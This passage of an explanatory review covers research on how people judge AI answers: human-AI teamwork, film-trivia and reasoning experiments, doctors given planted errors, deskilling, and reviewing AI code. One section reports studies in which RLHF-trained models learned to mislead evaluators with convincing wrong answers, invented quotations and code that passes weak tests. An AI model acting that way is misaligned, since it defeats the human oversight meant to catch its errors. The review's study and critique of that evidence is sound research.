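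The original team has since repeated the review for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers had not measured how the AI did alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but other features of those experiments may explain this.

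*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people who could work interactively with a model improved by 16 to 24 percentage points compared with working alone, even on questions the model could not answer by itself, which seems to contradict this. But the average gain is not evidence that they did better than both the person alone and the model alone. In a second set of data, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. A conversation may leave more room for a person's own thinking than a finished answer does.

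### Training on human approval

So far, the models' answers did not depend on who judged them. But companies also use human judgements to train models, and a model might learn from this which mistakes people fail to notice. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The company then trains the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

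Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Thirty-five people with reading experience had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students who knew how to program had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

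For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because the students tended to rely on a few simple tests. The evaluators approved more of the models' work after this training, although it was barely more often correct. The figures below are catch rates, unlike those from Shi and colleagues, because the evaluators had read the answers they were judging.

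| | Rise in approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, rewards for similar answers | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes for the stories both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the student wrote. The wrong answers about stories also became more consistent and came with more convincing invented quotations.

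Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast doubt on the cause. They wanted to build on the experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward answers for sounding right. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

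Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for general chatbot preferences, using the full stories and a newer model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. They found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the other two models or repeat the human evaluations.

The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique on LessWrong. They argued that many companies shorten texts in this way, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented its training as standard and mentioned neither the shortening nor the hidden story.

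The human results still show that evaluators can miss many more errors when a model that cannot answer correctly has learned to sound correct. They are weak evidence that ordinary training has the same effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but they argue that this experiment made the effect look too large.

The human approval used to train AI may also be less reliable than it looks. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people which of two texts they preferred, then secretly swapped some of their choices. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Separately, Wu corrupted half of the preferences used to train a reward model, then used the model to pick the best of several answers. Its picks were no better than random ones, but the scores it gave them kept rising.

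## Members of the public given wrong AI advice

In Shi and colleagues' study, the models made their own mistakes, so the researchers could not control who saw a wrong answer. Other researchers choose the mistakes in advance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 participants, using questions that the researchers expected an AI model to get wrong.

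The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Written sources rarely mention such details, so a model trained mostly on text is likely to invent them. The adviser, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

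### Five experiments on saying "I don't know"

In the first experiment, half of the participants could send each question to the model and read its reply before answering. About 10% of these requests failed, so in the second experiment the researchers replaced the live model with three of its earlier answers to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. One question was which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. The model's three answers were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, but the right answer is a sea monster or a griffin.

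The third experiment added a payment rule for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". Everyone rated their confidence after each question. The researchers worried that the ratings had encouraged guessing and that people had forgotten the payment rule, so in the fourth experiment they dropped the ratings and repeated the rule with every question. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results.

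| Experiment | People | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Live model | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2. Prepared answers | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3. Payment and confidence ratings | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4. Reminders of the payment | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
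| | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5. Advice shown automatically | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports the best-known figures side by side, but they come from different experiments. "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% in the second experiment. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9% on average across the unpaid groups in the last three. The confidence figures come only from the third experiment, where the average on a scale of 0 to 100 rose from 29.6 to 75.9 without payment and from 37.7 to 73.5 with it.

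If we read that scale as a probability, the unpaid participants without AI were well calibrated on average. They were about 30% confident, and 28% of their answers were correct. With AI, they were 76% confident, but 10% of their answers were correct.

The unpaid participants who saw the advice automatically seem to have copied most of it. They scored 7%. According to the researchers' answer key, one of the 18 prepared suggestions was right (the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green) and another was partly right, so someone who copied every suggestion would have scored about 6%, or 11% with credit for the partly right one.

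Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the advice led people to abandon answers they knew or could have reached. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. The answer key accepts "a car" for Monica's vehicle and "green" for the turtle, so a person who had seen none of the films could get two of the six questions right with obvious guesses, while participants without AI averaged fewer than two correct answers.

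Laziness may also explain part of the fall in "I don't know" answers, because the researchers counted blanks and random typing as "I don't know". A participant who wanted to finish quickly could leave a blank when working without AI, but copy the AI's suggestion when given one. That participant would seem to have become less willing to admit ignorance.

### Paying for accuracy

In the last two experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers by roughly 4 to 9 points whether or not people had AI, although one of these four increases could be due to chance. In the third experiment, payment made no clear difference. The researchers had predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, but they also expected having AI to weaken this effect, which it did not.

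Payment made people rely less on the AI. In the third experiment, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in the fourth, on 4.5 instead of 5.3. Accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 points in all three experiments. Some paid participants may have looked up the answers elsewhere, but the researchers did not record this.

Even so, most paid participants with AI answered far too often. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Based on the figures for the fifth experiment, the average participant would lose about 4 cents over six questions without AI and 39 cents with it, while someone who wrote "I don't know" six times would lose nothing.

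The sums were small, and larger ones might have had more effect. But participants had no way to discover that the adviser was unusually bad, because the published procedure includes no feedback after each question.

### Why these experiments cannot show whether AI does harm overall

An experiment that gives people deliberately wrong advice measures how susceptible they are to it. It does not show whether AI help is harmful on balance, because it leaves out nearly all the cases in which the help would have been good. Marcoccia and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are, and that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right.

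The study's supplement suggests that a better model could have produced a very different result. It gives three leading models' answers to the same six questions, as examples of how such models hallucinate. By the researchers' key, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered five of the six acceptably and failed only the question about Monica's vehicle. If participants had copied ChatGPT-5.5 as readily as they copied Step 3.5 Flash, they would have scored about 80%, roughly three times the score of people without AI.

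They would also have had no better way of noticing the one mistake, because the invented answers about Monica's vehicle look just like correct ones. For example, one of the prepared suggestions specifies a 2007 Fiat 500 and adds that the car is a notable part of her character.

### What people go by when they cannot check

People often judge a stranger's claim by how the person writes. This is useful because a person usually needs some knowledge of a subject to write a fluent, detailed and well-organised answer about it. A language model can write just as fluently when its facts are wrong. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus argues that chatbots pose a new problem for the strategies we use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources of information.

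Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several unnamed models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and found wrong answers credible if they were well written. Fluent language, a coherent structure and plausible-looking citations helped to hide errors. The evaluators also had trouble judging whether an answer was correct separately from whether it was relevant or consistent. However, the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so denser tasks may not be the only reason the evaluators came to rely more on surface features.

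A friendly manner can also lead people to trust a chatbot that gives wrong information. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational chatbot made people less biased against it for being a machine, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". According to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, the participants were 477 adults who read false health advice, and only about half of them used the fact check they were offered.

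*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) also found that people agreed with more of a chatbot's wrong answers when the chatbot was warmer. Whether answers got checked depended largely on the person, with some people checking every time and others never checking. A convenient fact-checking tool makes no difference to people who never check.

In a longer conversation, a model can persuade with more than style. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative when it was promoting the conspiracy. However, arguments against conspiracies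 produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction undid the effect of the false arguments. Still, people who judge an argument only by how good it sounds have little protection against a model that makes things up.

People can sometimes tell the difference, though. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 participants rated genuine text and text with minor or major hallucinations. A warning about hallucinations lowered their ratings of both kinds of false text but had no significant effect on their ratings of the genuine text. If they had no idea which text was false, the warning should have lowered all the ratings alike. They apparently had some sense of what was wrong and gave it more weight after the warning.

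### Cognitive surrender

The film questions were about details, such as the colour of a uniform, that people can't work out by reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions whose answers people could check by reasoning. Each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

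Participants answered seven such questions and could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. It was set to answer correctly about half the time. The first experiment had 359 participants and took place in a laboratory. People without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. People with AI got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly, including questions on which they didn't consult it. They were also more confident in their answers, at 77% compared with 65% for people without AI.

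Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from delegation, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the whole. They also distinguish it from automation bias, which they treat as a narrower concept covering particular errors.

In a second experiment, half of the participants had only 30 seconds per question. In a third, half received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The published catch rates and false alarm rates are for the answers that people asked to see.

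| | Wrong AI answers rejected (catch rate) | Right AI answers rejected (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20% | 7% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 25% | 20% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 28% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 20% | 12% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 42% | 8% |

With only 30 seconds, people were no more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one, though some may have run out of time before entering anything. When people received payment and feedback, they rejected wrong answers twice as often and right answers slightly less often, so they were better at telling the two apart. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The same people received both payment and feedback, so we can't tell which helped.

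The low catch rates exaggerate the AI's influence. Its wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people without AI got 54% of the questions wrong, presumably often by giving the same answers. Someone who already believes that the ball costs 10 cents will seem to follow an AI that gives that answer. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% with the wrong advice better measures the harm the advice did.

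These results also make it hard to tell how much people thought. Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify 73% of the cases in which people consulted a wrong AI as cognitive surrender, because they followed its answer, and 20% as delegation, because they rejected its answer and got the question right. But a person who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to, but that could be because they were better at these puzzles, not because they tried harder.

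The basic pattern appeared in all three experiments, and Marcoccia and colleagues found the same combination of lower accuracy and higher confidence with a different model and a very different kind of question. Whether "surrender" is the right name for it remains open to dispute.

### When following the AI is reasonable

Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". If an adviser is right more often than you are, and you can't tell which of its answers are wrong, you do best to follow all of them. You will then accept all its mistakes too, so you will look foolish in an experiment that shows you only those.

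Because Shaw and Nave included right answers as well as wrong ones, their results show how reliable the AI would have to be to help on balance. Let *s* be people's accuracy without AI, *g* their accuracy when the AI is right and *w* their accuracy when it is wrong. AI raises overall accuracy if the share of its answers that are right is above

(*s* − *w*) / (*g* − *w*).

In the first experiment, this threshold was about 36%. In the third, it was about 31% for people without payment or feedback and 53% for people with both, who did much better on their own, so bad advice could lower their scores more. The AI was right about half the time, so having it raised the accuracy of the unpaid participants in the third experiment, who were not trying very hard, from 42% to 50%. The paid participants, who tried harder, scored about the same with it (63%) as without it (64%). The threshold calculation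 assumes that people would treat the AI the same way however reliable it was, which may not be true.

People can also err by taking too little advice. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers and used their advice less than they could have. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, when moving halfway would have been more accurate. In such experiments, people usually give their own answer before they see the advice. Participants in the film experiments could ask the AI before trying to remember anything, and in the third experiment the unpaid participants asked it about 91% of the questions.

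A better test of whether people had stopped thinking would therefore record their own answers before showing them the AI's, which neither study did. Trust in a usually reliable adviser would be a poor excuse for giving up a correct answer they were sure of, especially if they could check it in a few seconds. Following the AI would be much easier to defend if they had no answer of their own.

If people's trust in an adviser is reasonable, it should also fall as the adviser's mistakes become apparent, and fall further when mistakes matter more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the paid participants, who learned after each question whether they had been right, rejected far more wrong answers than the others. This suggests that much of the unpaid participants' acceptance of wrong answers came from a lack of effort or information, not from an inability to judge. But participants' confidence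 was about the same whether the AI had been right or wrong, which is harder to reconcile with careful trust.

The fall in "I don't know" answers has two possible explanations. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. But people with AI were also far more confident, and someone who is 76% sure of an answer has good reason to give it, even if a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents. In that case, their mistake would be believing the AI, and answering would be reasonable given that belief. Comparing equally confident people with and without AI could separate the two explanations. If those with AI still said "I don't know" less often, their threshold had fallen. The third experiment collected a confidence rating for every question, but Marcoccia and colleagues report only the averages for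 each group.

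## Doctors given wrong AI advice

Most of the people who answered questions about films had no special knowledge to help them recognize a confident wrong answer. Doctors have years of training and regularly weigh conflicting evidence, so they should be better able to notice when AI is wrong about a patient.

### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from written descriptions. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations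 for three patients. The other 22 saw the originals.

The trial's registration, in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Under its scoring system, doctors named three possible diagnoses for each patient and listed findings for and against each, earning a point for every correct item. They then chose the most likely diagnosis, earning 18 points for the best answer or 9 for a reasonable one. They could also earn a point each for up to three suggested next steps. The three doctors who marked the answers did not know who had received the altered advice.

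| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Half of the altered group's recommendations were left unchanged. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, doctors lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably greater among those who read the wrong advice.

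The course did not fully protect the doctors from wrong AI advice. However, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm. No group worked without AI either, so we don't know whether the partly wrong advice was worse than no advice.

A later trial tested warnings meant to help doctors notice the errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 trained doctors worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied these ratings. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4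 to 13.9).

The warnings may work less well in practice, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one they are prone to make themselves. The result is also a poor measure of how well doctors find errors on their own, since the other models had already flagged the suspect answers.

### How much experience helps

Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

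| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the AI's suggestions were right. When they were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients, and AI systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than these suggestions were.

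*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) also found that training protected doctors from being influenced by AI. In a simulation of breast imaging decisions, the odds of being influenced were about 90% lower for the more highly trained residents than for the others, although there were only about 20 residents.

Inexperienced doctors also have the most to gain from good advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), AI help raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among nonspecialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists improved only slightly, and their gain could be due to chance.

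AI can also mislead doctors when it flags nothing. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error when their flight computer gave no alert.

Doctors also defer to human experts. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when researchers attributed it to a human expert. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Doctors may therefore find it hard to discover that an AI adviser is unreliable.

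### Whether doctors spoil good advice

If an AI system is more accurate than the doctor reviewing its answers, the doctor may replace right answers with wrong ones. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) treats this as a real possibility, citing comparisons in which AI did better than doctors at gathering information, diagnosing patients and choosing tests.

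In the best-known trial, which is older, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who had GPT-4 and conventional resources with doctors who had only conventional resources. The 26 fully qualified doctors and 24 residents had an hour to complete up to six vignettes, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

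GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same vignettes. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts, clung to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test these explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from doctors rejecting good advice rather than never getting it.

Doctors have since made better use of AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care than those without it, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But neither trial found clear evidence that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same on average across many kinds of work.

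### How both worries can be right

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology on 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with citations to guidelines, textbooks or case reports, and could change their own. Because their initial answers were recorded, researchers can count the good advice they rejected as well as the bad advice they accepted.

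The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with advice from CORA, an AI system. Doctors who were wrong switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had the right answer kept it 64.6% of the time. The published counts are enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473, of which 6 became wrong | 48, of which 17 became wrong |
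| Doctor wrong at first | 171, of which 110 became right | 44, of which none became right |

CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors did much better with it than without it, but they would have done even better by copying all of its answers. Their final answers were wrong in 67 cases where CORA was right, and right in only 31 cases where CORA was wrong.

Whether review by a doctor helps therefore depends on how often the AI errs. These doctors ended up with the right answer in 34% of the cases where CORA was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 10% of the cases where it was right. If those rates and the doctors' unaided accuracy in each kind of case stayed the same, but CORA's error rate changed, the most accurate arrangement would be:

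| Share of CORA's answers that are wrong | Most accurate arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below about 24% | CORA alone |
| About 24% to 47% | Doctor with CORA |
| Above about 47% | Doctor alone |

The exact boundaries are uncertain because they are based on only 92 wrong answers and because doctors might become more suspicious of an AI that made more mistakes. But the calculation shows why the trials can seem to contradict each other. Qazi and colleagues altered half of the recommendations, so their trial would fall near the point where these doctors would do better without AI. Goh and colleagues used vignettes on which GPT-4 scored very well, so doctors had few errors to correct and many chances to overrule good advice.

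Better models make it more common for doctors to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The doctors in this study saw answers from a version of CORA built on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model. On a larger set of dermatology questions, CORA built on GPT-5 was right 93% of the time. If doctors reviewed 100 of its answers and made corrections and mistakes at the same rates as in the study, they would correct two or three of the seven wrong answers and change nine or ten of the 93 right ones to wrong answers. This comparison counts every mistake equally, so review could still be worthwhile if the errors doctors caught were much more dangerous than the ones they introduced.

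A low error rate also limits the harm from trusting AI too much. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists. The pathologists' diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these, but most of the matches don't show overreliance, because in 81 of them the pathologists had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, they had been right without AI. Overall, diagnoses improved with AI more often than they got worse.

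The dermatology doctors relied heavily on whether the citations seemed to support CORA's answer. This was a sensible guide, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions with a supporting citation and 66% of the others. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors who had been right kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support the wrong answer. Some doctors may have judged a citation supportive because they already found the answer convincing, so the citations may not have caused all of these changes of answer.

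### Detection rates after AI arrives

Regular use of AI could also weaken the skills that doctors need to check it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one.

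*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen. It was on or off depending on the date, so the same endoscopists worked with and without it. Each of the 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In the three months before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the rate in colonoscopies without AI fell to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists had become less motivated and focused when working without AI.

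However, the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients examined without AI were slightly younger in the second period, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that might have changed.

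The results with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% before it was introduced, although the same device had increased detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial. If the endoscopists had only become worse at working without AI, their rate with it should have been above 28.4%. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that doctors in the control groups of earlier trials had also lost skill, making AI look more useful than it was.

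The fall was also much larger among the five female endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their rate may have been unusually high by chance in the first period, in which case some of the fall would have happened without AI.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists may simply move their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed when AI fails, and recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test whether the effect is real.

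A longer study in Japan, Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), followed endoscopists at one centre for three years. It compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies and found that the endoscopists did not get worse at detecting adenomas without AI. Those who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, while the others stayed about the same. But the research team included developers of the AI system, and none of the endoscopists were beginners, who might be the most likely to depend on AI.

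Losing a skill may not matter if doctors no longer need it. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, they could handle many of the complications without opening it. A study of more than 334,000 US colonoscopies, reported in Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026), found that AI helps endoscopists of all skill levels detect adenomas while it is switched on. But doctors who have to catch what the AI misses still need to be able to find it themselves.

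### What written cases leave out

Before a doctor reads a vignette, someone has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to include. Even *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), which used real patients' cases, left out the history and physical examination. A good score on such cases doesn't show how well AI would do if it had to gather the information itself, or if the doctor had missed something important. Written cases could also underestimate what doctors add, because a doctor who sees the patient may notice a fact that would expose the AI's mistake.

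*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a more realistic setting, in which doctors heard spoken AI suggestions while they were still questioning the patient in a simulated consultation. It still found signs of overreliance.

Written cases also don't test how doctors use AI over a full working day. In *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a Canadian analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies, endoscopists who used AI found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day, compared with 39.4% without it. From the fourth patient on, the rates were 39.9% with AI and 40.9% without. The researchers suspected that repeated alerts had tired the endoscopists, who may have become more likely to dismiss good advice as the day went on.

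In a trial, the researchers know how often the advice is wrong, but a doctor at work usually doesn't. Sánchez gives the example of a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who saw one alert at a time would have had trouble working out how often the program was wrong.

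The best evidence from real practice is more encouraging. A Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the reduced reading does not seem to have led to more missed cancers. No group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether radiologists with AI did better or worse than AI would have done by itself.

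## Programmers reviewing code written by AI

Code looks like the easiest kind of AI work to evaluate. A programmer can run a program and see what it does within seconds, while a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Programmers also write *tests*, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Once somebody has written the tests, a computer can check any number of AI attempts with almost no extra work.

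However, a test checks only the inputs somebody thought of, whereas a proof checker such as Lean checks that a theorem holds in every case. Suppose a programmer asks an AI model for a function that splits a restaurant bill equally. Amounts are in cents, and the `//` sign divides and drops any remainder.

```
def split_bill(total, people):
    return [total // people] * people
```

The programmer's tests split $30 among three people and $5 between two, and the function passes both. But if three people split $10, it charges each of them $3.33, and the restaurant is a cent short. A test with an amount that doesn't divide evenly would expose the mistake. The request didn't cover who pays the extra cent, so the programmer would then have to decide.

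Tests are even less likely to expose security flaws, because an attacker looks for inputs that ordinary users would never enter. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that should open only the files in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked that a file's location began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir-private". Code can also pass every test and still be so badly organised that the next programmer struggles to change it.

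### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes its tests

To test how much these problems matter, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). Its changes passed the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes and found none usable without further work.

Four of the 15 changes had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on the whole task. These estimates were rough, and the staff who made them did not run the projects. Both projects also had stricter standards than most software.

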